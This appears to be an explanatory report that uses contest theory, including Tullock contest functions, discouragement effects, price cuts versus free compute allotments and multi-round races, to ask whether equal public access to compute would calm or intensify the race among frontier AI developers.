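# Would equal access to public compute calm or intensify the race to build advanced AI?

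## Public compute, AI races and what counts as calming one

Public compute is computing power for AI that one or more governments pay for and allocate to users. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) notes that governments have long supplied computing power for work such as weather forecasting. The newer programmes are for AI, and most of their users so far are university researchers and small firms. Some proposals go further and would give many developers the means to train the most advanced ("frontier") models.

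A few companies are spending enormous sums to build those models ahead of one another, and many people worry that the hurry makes them careless about safety. Wider access to compute could slow these companies down or drive them harder. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how rivals spend money and effort to win a prize, gives reasons to expect either.

### Compute and who holds it

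*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer uses. A developer can use compute to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. These activities share the same chips, so an hour of compute used for one is unavailable for the others.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats growth in compute as the main physical trend behind progress at the frontier, though talent, data and ideas matter too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

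Ownership of these chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Google rents out much of what it owns. The best figures for use are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which put OpenAI first at the end of 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with about 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory with 1 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but the largest of these users probably has around three times as much compute as the smallest. In what follows, the leader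 is the developer with cheaper or more compute, and the laggard is the one with costlier or less compute.

Public budgets are much smaller. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main American public compute programme, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic spends that much in about eight hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because the award pays for coordination, a web portal and user support, but no chips. Britain has committed £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's policy entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).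 That is a better match, and it equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending.

### Three ways to share it

Public compute is a price cut when it lowers the cost of each additional unit a developer uses. One example is India's subsidised marketplace for AI chips, which the Global Network Initiative's *Investments in AI Infrastructure* lists among government interventions.

A free allotment is a fixed amount of compute that a developer gets at no charge before paying full price for more. Britain's AI Research Resource, which allocates time on two public clusters to researchers and small firms, is close to this model.

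A price cut and a free allotment of compute can cost the government the same amount but affect a developer's decision to expand differently. If a developer uses 100 hours of compute at $2 an hour, the government could halve the price or give away 50 of the hours. Either way, the developer and the government each pay $100. But the 101st hour costs the developer $1 under the price cut and $2 under the allotment, and a developer deciding whether to expand looks at the cost of that next hour.

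The remaining form is a pooled international facility, which several governments jointly fund, sharing its machines or results. The closest current project is the European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories". According to interface, a European technology policy think tank, the European Commission first proposed five, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of each site's capital cost.

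### Contests and decisiveness

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) defines contests as games in which each player exerts effort to raise its probability of winning a prize. Its examples include lawsuits, advertising, patent races and wars. Unlike buyers in an ordinary purchase, who get the goods they pay for, some contestants exert effort and get nothing for it, as the losing side in a lawsuit does.

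Frontier AI shows this feature strongly. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from the company's filing with the US securities regulator that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. But much of its revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment, who can leave if a rival's model is better.

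To reason about a contest one needs a rule that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. Economists call this rule the contest success function. The most common version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, says that if two developers spend x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the "mass effect parameter". Suppose the leader spends 3 and the laggard 1. If r = 1, the odds are 3 to 1 and the leader wins 75% of the time. If r = 2, each side's spending is squared, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the leader wins 90% of the time. For a given r, the odds depend only on the ratio of spending, so $30 billion against $10 billion gives the same odds as $3 billion against $1 billion.

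The last column below matters more for a race. It gives a developer's chance of winning if it starts level with its rival and then spends 10% more.

| Decisiveness (r) | Spending 3 against 1 | Spending 1.1 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 75% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 61.7% |

At r = 0 the contest is a lottery, and money spent on it is wasted. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches what Jia and colleagues describe as an all-pay auction, where the highest spender is certain to win. For level rivals, spending the extra 10% raises the chance of winning about twice as much at r = 2 as at r = 1, so they have about twice the reason to spend it.

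For AI, r combines how reliably compute turns into a better model, how much luck and clever ideas matter, and whether the best model takes the whole market or only a larger share of it. It is hard to measure. Gan uses a related formula based on dates of arrival, and chooses the value of decisiveness at which the model's three labs would put half their compute into capability research, rather than estimating it from data. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

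### Two effects that pull apart

Giving every developer the same amount of free compute makes differences in their own spending matter less. If a government gives 2 units each to developers that spent 3 and 1, they have 5 and 3, and with r = 1 the leader's chance of winning falls from 75% to 62.5%. Further spending also has less effect. When two developers have spent 1 unit each, an extra 0.1 raises a developer's chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, but only by 0.8 points if both also have the 2 free units. The simplest way to represent this in the basic model is to lower r, which weakens the incentive to spend.

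In Gan's model, halving the decisiveness of the contest cuts the share of compute that labs put into capability research from 50% to 8%. These figures come from a scenario with assumed inputs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The model also cannot show what happens when a compute gap between labs closes, because its labs are identical and start with the same compute.

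The other effect is that closely matched rivals compete harder. A laggard with little hope of winning saves its money, and a leader with no close rival can ease off, which economists call the discouragement effect. *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) counts low effort among the undesirable results of unequal ability and surveys the policies organisers use to restore competitive balance. Sports leagues and employers usually want more effort, but people who fear an AI race want less, so for them the same literature is a warning about closing the gap.

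So equal access reduces spending only if the fall in decisiveness outweighs the extra effort that closer rivals make. That fall may not happen. Hirshleifer sets out a second family of formulas, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the rivals' efforts rather than their ratio. Under those formulas, giving each side 2 more units leaves their chances unchanged, since 5 minus 3 is the same as 3 minus 1. Whether a shared baseline of compute makes further compute less decisive depends on how AI development works, but choosing a formula can amount to assuming the answer.

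### What "racing" can mean

Calming the race can mean reducing any of three measures of racing. The first is private spending, what developers themselves pay to compete. The second is total capability effort, all the compute used to advance capability, whoever paid for it. The third is disaster risk, the probability that unsafe development harms everyone. A policy can improve one of these measures while worsening another.

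Private spending can fall while total capability effort rises. In a hypothetical case, two developers each buy 100 units of compute for capability research. A government then gives each of them 40 units free, and each cuts its own purchases to 80. Private spending falls from 200 to 160, but total capability effort rises from 200 to 240. An investor would be right to call this a calmer race, and a person worried about the speed of AI progress would also be right to call it a faster one.

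Disaster risk can also fall while labs put more effort into racing. In one version of Gan's model, a rule forces every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by racing harder, putting the entire remaining 75% into capability research, up from 50%, and leaving nothing for customers. Yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, because the added safety knowledge reduces risk more than the added speed increases it. The 75% starting risk is a scenario input that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range.

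A slower race can also be more dangerous. In the same model, danger comes partly from training new systems whose properties nobody yet knows, and partly from each month a powerful system is in use. Slowing down helps because it gives safety research time to accumulate. If that research produced nothing, delay would only add months of exposure.

### What public compute is for

Governments have seldom proposed public compute as a way to slow AI development. Bruch lists NAIRR's goals as speeding up discovery, training a workforce, increasing the use of public and private resources, and advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". The last goal is the closest to safety, but it concerns what researchers study, not how fast companies develop AI. The NSF also presents the programme as a contribution to American leadership in science and technology.

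The usual argument for public compute is that it gives researchers access to computing power. Klosowski (2026) makes the case for shared computing in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, citing a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. Proponents also hope, as the Ada Lovelace Institute reports, that public investment will increase competition by narrowing the "compute divide" that let a few companies dominate the market. A policy that achieved this might well intensify the race on the first two measures.

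National rivalry is a further motive for public compute. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives both wider access and national competitiveness as reasons public compute matters. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises dedicated compute to both the country's Sovereign AI Unit and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers. The institute's share could lower disaster risk without affecting what companies spend. Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy.

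Outsiders judge public compute programmes by whether they calm the race, but a programme that doesn't may still be doing exactly what its founders wanted. Most existing programmes would be hard to judge this way because they don't serve the five developers with the most compute.

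## Contest theory: how closing the gap between rivals changes spending

A contest success function turns effort into chances of winning, but it doesn't determine how much effort the rivals will choose. That depends on what the prize is worth and what compute costs each of them. Given both, one can compare how much shared compute may reduce the contest's decisiveness with how much harder closer rivals would compete.

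### What two unequal rivals spend

Suppose the winner gets a prize worth V and the loser gets nothing. The leader pays c1 for each unit of compute and the laggard pays c2, which is higher. They choose how much to buy at the same moment, each knows the other's costs, and both care only about expected profit. If the leader buys x units and the laggard buys y, the leader's expected profit is

V · x^r / (x^r + y^r) − c1·x.

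The leader keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much to its expected prize as the unit costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives that point:

r · V · x^(r−1) · y^r / (x^r + y^r)^2 = c1.

Multiplying both sides by x turns the right-hand side into the leader's whole spending:

r · V · x^r · y^r / (x^r + y^r)^2 = c1·x.

The laggard's condition, multiplied by y, has exactly the same left-hand side, with c2·y on the right. So c1·x = c2·y, and the two developers spend the same sum of money however unequal their costs are. The leader simply gets more compute for it. If k is the cost ratio c2/c1, the leader ends up with k times the laggard's compute and wins with probability k^r / (1 + k^r). Putting x = k·y into the last equation gives total private spending:

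2rV · k^r / (1 + k^r)^2.

This formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If compute became twice as expensive for both developers, each would buy half as much and spend the same amount.

If the prize is 1, r = 1 and the laggard pays three times as much as the leader per unit of effort, the leader wins 75% of the time. Each developer spends 0.1875, for a total of 0.375. If the laggard's cost falls to the leader's, each wins half the time and spends 0.25, so total spending rises by a third to 0.5. The laggard's expected profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.25, but the leader's falls from 0.5625 to 0.25, so their combined profit falls.

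In the textbook discouragement effect, rivals spend less when they are unevenly matched, so closing the gap between them raises spending. Each side spends r·V·p(1 − p), where p is the leader's chance of winning, so spending peaks when p is one half. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* gives the same peak for rivals who differ in ability rather than cost.

The formula fails when decisiveness is too high. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives the limit, which in the present notation is r = 1 + 1/k^r. Above it, the laggard would lose money on average by matching the leader's spending, so it would do better to buy nothing. The limit is r = 2 for level rivals and about r = 1.25 for rivals with a threefold cost gap.

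### The break-even fall in decisiveness

Public compute might close the cost gap and make further compute less decisive at the same time. Two level rivals facing a new, lower decisiveness r′ spend r′V/2 in total. That is less than the unequal rivals spent only if r′ is below

r · 4k^r / (1 + k^r)^2.

The fraction after r equals 4p(1 − p), so the leader's chance of winning, p, determines it. The table starts from r = 1 and a prize of 1.

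| Laggard's cost relative to leader's (k) | Leader's chance of winning | Total spending before | Total spending once level, r unchanged | Decisiveness must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

If the laggard pays 50% more than the leader for the same compute, closing the gap raises spending, but a 4% fall in the contest's decisiveness cancels the increase. If the laggard pays nine times as much, the fall must be 64%. The required fall is larger because both rivals spend little when the gap is that wide. The laggard has only a 10% chance of winning and the leader has little to fear, so closing the gap raises their spending much more.

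Closing only part of a large gap still raises total spending. If the laggard's cost falls from nine times the leader's to three times, total spending rises from 0.18 to 0.375. Decisiveness would then have to fall to about 0.38 to cancel the increase, almost as far as if the gap had closed completely.

The starting level of decisiveness matters too. If r is only 0.5, because luck and ideas count for a lot, a cost gap gives the leader less of an advantage, so closing it adds less spending. The break-even falls are then 1%, 7% and 25% for the same three gaps.

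In the model, the ratio of compute equals the ratio of costs. The chip-use estimates in the previous section put the largest of five frontier AI developers at around three times the compute of the smallest, which would correspond to k = 3 if those two were racing alone. Bringing the smaller developer level with the larger would then raise spending unless decisiveness fell by at least a quarter. A fall that large is possible, but it would take a lot of public compute. In the earlier example of two equally matched developers, free compute worth twice what each had bought cut the effect of a little extra spending to a third, which would be enough to cancel even the closing of a ninefold gap. No government has offered frontier developers anything close to that much compute.

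### When the highest spender always wins

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1995) note in *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information* that economists often model research races as all-pay auctions, the limiting case of a contest as decisiveness (r) increases. Sahm's results show that two rivals are already in the same position as bidders in an all-pay auction at any r above 2.

In such a race, each developer has to choose its amount of compute at random, because its rival would respond to any fixed amount by buying slightly more or giving up. The laggard never spends more than the prize's value of 1. With a threefold cost gap, the leader can buy the same amount of compute for 0.333, so it never spends more than that. Its spending is random between 0 and 0.333 and averages 0.167. The laggard spends nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise spends a random amount between 0 and 1, so its spending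 also averages 0.167 overall. Their combined spending averages 0.333.

Once the laggard's cost matches the leader's, each developer spends a random amount between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Their combined spending averages 1, the value of the whole prize. Closing the gap triples spending here, whereas closing the same gap at r = 1 added a third. To cancel this increase, decisiveness would have to fall from 2 or more to below 0.67.

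A fall in decisiveness can also raise spending if the cost gap remains. Sahm proves that total effort between unequal rivals first rises and then falls as decisiveness increases. With a threefold gap, total spending peaks at about 0.40 when r is 1.25 and drops to 0.333 by r = 2. Making compute matter somewhat less in a very decisive race between such rivals therefore raises spending, because the laggard now has a reason to try. The more unequal the rivals are, the lower the r at which spending peaks. With a ninefold gap, the peak is at about 0.7, so cutting r from 1 to 0.7 raises spending from 0.18 to 0.20. Spending falls below its original level only if r drops below about 0.46.

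Mealem and Nitzan's *Discrimination in Contests* surveys ways an organiser can reduce the inequality in a contest to draw out more effort, including changing the exponent in the contest success function, which sets how decisive spending is. Lower decisiveness weakens the reward for each extra unit of compute, but it also brings the two sides' chances closer together. In a lopsided race, the second effect can outweigh the first, so that spending rises.

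### The case against the discouragement effect

All the results so far come from one family of formulas. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue that this is a serious weakness. They show that the discouragement effect, which economists routinely cite as a general reason to level contests, has no robust foundation in static contests, where rivals choose their effort once.

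In contest theory, a contestant's type is the trait that makes it strong or weak, such as its ability or its costs. In some models, types are relative, meaning only the comparison between contestants matters, so improving two evenly matched contestants by the same amount leaves their effort unchanged. In models with absolute types, the same improvement changes how hard they work.

Models with relative types isolate the effect of inequality, because equally matched rivals exert the same effort whatever their common strength. Under mild conditions, total effort in these models moves steadily in one direction as the strong contestant gets stronger and the weak one weaker, but the direction depends on the model. In a Tullock contest where ability multiplies effort, inequality lowers total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin also give a model in which inequality raises it.

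In that model the leader's chance of winning is

1/2 + t·e1 − e2/t,

where e1 and e2 are the leader's and laggard's efforts and t is the size of the leader's advantage. At t = 1 the two are level. A larger t makes the leader's effort count for more and the laggard's count for less. Suppose that effort e costs 2e². (Drugov and Ryvkin's own example has a lower cost, but with this one neither side would do better by giving up.) An extra unit of effort is worth t to the leader and 1/t to the laggard, and the marginal cost of effort is 4e, so the leader exerts t/4 and the laggard 1/(4t). Level rivals exert 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. At t = 1.2 the leader exerts 0.3 and the laggard 0.208, so total effort is 0.508, even though the leader now wins 69% of the time.

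The laggard cuts back, but the leader increases its effort by more. The leader has no reason to ease off because extra effort improves its chances by the same amount however far ahead it is.

One counterexample disproves a general law, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. In this one, total effort rises by less than 2%. The model also fits compute badly, because the laggard's chips do not work any worse when the leader gets cheaper ones.

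Drugov and Ryvkin also criticize the explanation for the effect, in which the laggard gets discouraged and the leader then eases off. When contestants start out equal, a small advantage normally makes one work harder and the other work less, by nearly the same amount. The only widely used model they know of in which both cut back, along with its mathematical equivalents, is the Tullock model with ability multiplying effort. At r = 1, effort in that model is the same quantity as private spending in the derivation above. The result that both developers always spend the same sum is a special feature of that model, and real AI developers may well behave differently.

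They reject the inference that rivals must be spending less than evenly matched rivals would just because they are unequal, but they don't conclude that inequality never discourages anyone. The model that predicts discouragement might describe a particular contest well, and people might lose heart for psychological reasons that the standard models ignore.

### Helping the laggard or hindering the leader

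Models with absolute types raise a more practical question, because in them the effect of equality depends on how a policy brings it about. Total compute in the basic model belongs to this class, although total spending doesn't. At r = 1, dividing each developer's spending by its unit cost and adding the results gives

total compute = V / (c1 + c2).

If compute costs the leader 1 and the laggard 3, a government could close the gap by lowering the laggard's cost to 1, raising the leader's to 3, or setting both at 2.

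| Unit costs (leader, laggard) | Policy | Private spending | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | None | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | Help the laggard | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 2 | Meet halfway | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 3 | Hinder the leader | 0.5 | 0.167 |

All three policies raise private spending by a third, but helping the laggard doubles total compute, meeting halfway leaves it unchanged, and hindering the leader cuts it by a third. If all of this compute goes into advancing AI, the last column shows total capability effort, the second measure of racing. Equalising the rivals can therefore raise or lower that effort, depending on how it is done.

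Drugov and Ryvkin prove that this is a general feature of contests with absolute types. Total effort always depends on some average of the two types, so equalising the rivals changes the total if and only if it changes that average. For total compute at r = 1, that average is the ordinary average of the two costs. Closing the gap therefore reduces total compute only if the new common cost is higher than the old average, which was 2 in this example.

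Public compute normally helps the laggard, and of the three policies, that is the worst for anyone who wants less total compute. It also raises the break-even fall in decisiveness. With a threefold gap, a 25% fall keeps private spending from rising, but it takes a 50% fall to keep total compute from rising. With a ninefold gap, the required falls are 64% and 80%. The policy is also expensive. If the laggard's chips still cost 3 to supply and a government pays the difference, the 0.25 units that the laggard buys cost the government 0.5, as much as the two developers spend together.

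Hindering the leader looks better on this measure, but it does not lower total compute in every kind of contest. Chowdhury and colleagues report the economist Marco Runkel's finding that raising the strongest player's costs makes a contest closer but lowers total performance. This result does not hold in the all-pay auction. There, rivals with costs of 1 and 3 together buy 0.222 units of compute on average. Raising the leader's cost to 3 increases the total to 0.333, because the closer contest adds more compute than the higher cost removes. With equal costs, total compute in a race this decisive would fall below 0.222 only if the cost exceeded 4.5, so a government would have to raise the laggard's cost too.

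Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, studies a wide family of contests that includes the Tullock contest and the standard economic model of promotion tournaments. In these contests, effort and luck together determine each contestant's performance, and the best performance wins. Kirkegaard finds no robust rule for how total effort changes when two rivals become more unequal, which agrees with Drugov and Ryvkin.

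Two narrower results hold across the family, provided that luck affects both contestants in the same way. If the laggard becomes weaker, both contestants put in less effort. If the leader becomes stronger, it puts in more effort and the laggard puts in less. This is because a leader responds to extra effort from its rival by increasing its own, while a laggard responds by reducing its own.

Applied in reverse, these results imply that strengthening a laggard that stays behind makes both sides work harder. Weakening the leader instead makes the leader work less and the laggard work more, so total effort could rise or fall. The worry that public compute could intensify a race therefore depends only on the narrower claim about helping a laggard, which has much firmer support than the general discouragement effect that Drugov and Ryvkin reject.

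The main weakness of that claim is the condition about luck. Kirkegaard's example is a product developer who is better at unconventional thinking and therefore gets more variable results. A small AI laboratory betting on an unusual method could be in the same position against a large one that scales up a familiar method. The leader might then not increase its own effort when the laggard does. Kirkegaard recovers the two results for only some contests of this kind, broadly those in which the stronger side's methods are both more productive and more responsive to effort.

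### Races that unfold over time

AI developers release a model, see how it compares with their rivals' models and then decide how much to spend on the next one. Economists studied races of this kind in the 1980s, mostly with patents in mind. Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap between them shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) reached a similar result in *Dynamic R&D Competition* for a race with two stages, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

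A small example shows why. Two developers with equal costs compete in a series of rounds, and the first to win two rounds takes a prize of 1. Each round is a Tullock contest with r = 1. The way to solve it is to start at the end:

- At one win each, the next round decides everything. Each developer spends 0.25, so the total is 0.5, and each has an expected profit of 0.25.
- At one win to none, the leader would gain 0.75 by winning the next round, because it would have the whole prize instead of a tied race worth 0.25. The laggard would gain only 0.25, because winning just makes it level. They spend 0.188 between them, and the leader wins 75% of the time.
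- At the start, each would gain 0.656 by going ahead rather than falling behind, and they spend 0.328 between them.

Spending is highest when the developers are level near the finish and lowest when one is ahead. They began as equals, so the discouragement comes entirely from the first result.

Suppose a government brings the laggard level with the leader after the first round. If the developers did not expect this, they spend a further 0.5 on average, compared with 0.31 without the intervention, counting the 25% chance of a third round. If both know from the beginning that the government will erase any early lead, they have no reason to compete for one, so they spend nothing in the first round and 0.5 in the last. That is less than the 0.64 they would spend over the whole race without intervention.

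The timing and predictability of public compute could therefore matter as much as its size. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a related finding by the economist Margaret Meyer that, in competition for promotion, favouring the loser of the first round weakens effort in that round, while favouring the winner weakens effort in the second. It would be hard for a government to calm the AI race this way, because developers would have to believe years in advance that it would cancel a lead completely, including any part that comes from talent, data or customers rather than compute.

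Researchers also disagree about how far a competitor can fall behind and still be in the race. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on contests with random progress, identifies two main outcomes in the patent-race literature: in some models a slight advantage makes the opponent drop out at once, while in others the leader tends to pull further ahead and the follower keeps going for a time. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, analyse a race in which every round is an all-pay auction. Drugov and Ryvkin note that a trailing player in such a race gives up immediately if winning a single round earns no prize. They add that the trailing player may instead make a last stand if losing the whole contest carries a penalty and players discount the future.

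Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe an intermediate case in which firms compete vigorously when they are nearly even, and the others drop out once one is far enough ahead. A small lead doesn't end the race because the follower can still overtake the leader. Research may have to pass through separate steps, so a firm behind in the current step can still reach the next one first. Or firms may learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader can respond.

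Both reasons are plausible for AI, where a new training method can change the ranking of competitors and companies keep much of their work secret until release. Laboratory evidence for these models is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found the highest effort among tied players, while *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* provided only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model. If Fudenberg and colleagues are right, the effect of public compute depends heavily on who receives it. Extra compute will change nothing for a developer that has dropped out and would still be too far behind to try. But the same compute could bring back a developer that was just short of being able to leapfrog the leader, and the leader would then have to spend more to stay ahead.

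## Contest theory: cheaper compute, free allotments and new entrants

Besides closing the cost gap between two rivals, a government can widen access to compute by cutting the price for everyone, giving away a fixed amount, or bringing in developers that would otherwise stay out of the race.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

In the earlier example with a prize of 1, r = 1 and unit costs of 1 and 3, the leader buys 0.1875 units and the laggard 0.0625. Total compute is 0.25 and private spending is 0.375.

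Suppose a government now pays half of every bill. The ratio of the two costs stays the same, so private spending does too, but it buys twice as much compute, for a total of 0.5. The government pays another 0.375.

*Search Contests* (2026) has a similar result for rivals who pay for random draws one after another until they have one good enough to compete with, as a laboratory might run a series of experiments. Their total spending equals the value of the prize whatever a draw costs, so halving the cost doubles the number of draws. This result depends on the number of draws being unlimited.

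Some governments already subsidise compute for AI companies. Beijing's municipal government spends 100 million RMB a year on compute subsidies for firms that offer large-model services, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). The paper models a subsidy as a proportional cut in the developer's compute costs. In this model, the benefit ultimately reaches consumers, whom contest models leave out, but the subsidy is a cost-effective way to help them only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap without it.

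### A fixed amount free of charge

If each developer instead gets z units free and buys x1 or x2 units on top, the leader's chance of winning is

(x1 + z) / (x1 + x2 + 2z).

*A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter* (Amegashie, 2006) proposed a formula of this kind for studying luck, in which a constant z gives each contestant some chance of winning however little it spends. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) states that under this formula, each of n identical contestants competing for a prize V spends (n − 1)V/n² − z. For two contestants and a prize of 1, that is 0.25 − z. If z is read as a free allotment, each free unit reduces each contestant's spending by one unit, and spending stops once z reaches 0.25.

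Free chips work as well as bought ones, and a small free allotment doesn't change the price of the next chip, so the developer stops at the same total and buys fewer. Among Drugov and Ryvkin's examples of contests with absolute types, lower costs raise total effort and free additions reduce it.

With unequal costs of 1 and 3, the effect comes in stages.

| Free units for each | Leader buys | Laggard buys | Private spending | Total compute | Leader's chance |
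|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.1375 | 0.0125 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.316 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

At 0.05 units each, the policy only saves the developers money. Their purchases fall one for one, and the race is otherwise unchanged.

With an allotment of 0.10 each, the laggard has more compute than the 0.0625 it would have bought, so it buys nothing. The leader, now facing a stronger rival, buys until z divided by the square of total compute equals its unit cost of 1. Total compute is then the square root of z, or 0.316. The leader's compute rises from 0.1875 to 0.216, even though it buys less than before. With an allotment of 0.25 each, neither buys any, and total compute is twice what it was without the policy.

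Judged by private spending alone, a free allotment is the same thing as a less decisive contest. Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules*, measure noise by how much a 1% increase in effort raises a contestant's chance of winning when all are level. By that measure, two level developers who each buy x units and get z free are in a contest with decisiveness

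x / (x + z),

which is the share of their compute that they pay for. If both face a cost of 1 and get 0.125 units free, each buys another 0.125. Decisiveness is then 0.5 instead of 1, and private spending halves from 0.5 to 0.25, as the basic model predicts. But total compute is still 0.5, because the government has supplied the other half. The break-even falls in decisiveness worked out earlier count only what developers buy. A free allotment can pass that test without reducing total capability effort at all.

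The match with a lower r holds only at a given level of spending, and Balart and colleagues find that Amegashie's formula is not fully equivalent to a Tullock contest. In practice, a fixed allotment reduces spending by a smaller share as the prize grows. With 0.1 units free, two evenly matched developers each buy 0.15 units if the prize is 1. If the prize doubles, each buys 0.4, which is 2.7 times as much.

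Still, free allotments keep both private spending and total compute much lower than price cuts do. If the government in the earlier example spent its 0.375 on free compute at the prices the developers face, it could give each developer about 0.094 units. Private spending would fall to 0.119, and total compute would be 0.306. The price cut left private spending at 0.375 and raised total compute to 0.5.

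Free units replace purchased units one for one only if the price per unit is constant. In a hypothetical case near the start, two developers each bought 100 units, received 40 free and cut their purchases to 80. At a constant price, in the model they would each cut to 60, leaving their combined compute at 200. If the cost of each further unit rises in proportion to the amount bought, they would cut only to about 82, and the total would rise to 244. Buying less makes the last unit cheaper, so the free allotment acts partly as a price cut.

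Contest theorists call a free addition of this kind a head start. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, regards Amegashie's constant as an early prototype. Yu also reports the criticism that such formulas are ad hoc, because whoever awards a prize usually sees noisy results rather than effort and cannot simply add to the effort. That criticism is weaker here, because a government can give competitors actual chips.

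### Holding back without an agreement

Free compute might also help rivals restrain themselves. Boudreau and Shunda study identical contestants who compete repeatedly. Each spends nothing as long as nobody else has spent anything. If anyone does, they all return to normal spending permanently. This informal truce holds if the contestants care enough about later rounds.

For two developers with no free compute, the paper's condition for a truce requires each to value profit in the next round at at least 67% of the same profit now. If each gets 0.1 units of free compute, 31% is enough. Without free compute, a developer that broke the truce could win the round by spending almost nothing. If its rival has free compute, it has to spend more to break the truce and gains less from doing so.

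Under the truce the developers use only their free compute, 0.2 units in all, compared with 0.5 under normal competition. Equal access could therefore reduce total capability effort if it made possible a truce that would otherwise have failed. The argument needs a race with no final round and rivals who can see each other's effort, and frontier AI may have neither. It also depends on how the contest becomes less decisive. Boudreau and Shunda contrast their result with that of the economists Sherrill Shaffer and Jason Shogren, who found that lowering the exponent r makes a truce harder to keep, because a return to normal competition is then a milder punishment.

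### Equal and targeted access

As long as both developers are still buying compute, total compute doesn't depend on which of them gets the free units. Each free unit replaces one the recipient would have bought, so the rival sees no change. The division matters once a developer gets more free units than it would have bought. Suppose the government has 0.25 units to give away, and costs are again 1 and 3.

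| Who gets the 0.25 units | Leader buys | Laggard buys | Private spending | Total compute | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Half each | 0.104 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.354 | 65% |
| All to the laggard | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| All to the leader | 0 | 0.039 | 0.116 | 0.289 | 87% |

If the laggard gets all the free compute, the leader buys a third more than before. Total private spending still falls because the laggard stops buying, but it falls much less than under an equal split, and total compute doubles. The leader buys less when it receives free compute itself, because that compute replaces its own purchases.

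A larger equal allotment of 0.25 units each would produce the same even odds and the same total compute as giving 0.25 to the laggard alone, but the government would supply all of the compute, whereas under the targeted policy the leader buys half. For a fixed public budget, though, equal access is calmer than targeted access on both measures. Giving the whole budget to the leader adds the least to total compute, but few people would want a public programme that entrenches the strongest company.

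Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, study the same problem for an organiser who wants to maximise effort. Their lottery contest is the Tullock contest with r = 1. They find that head starts either don't raise the contestants' total effort or raise it by leaving only the strongest contestant active. That contestant then competes against the others' head starts as if against one equally strong opponent.

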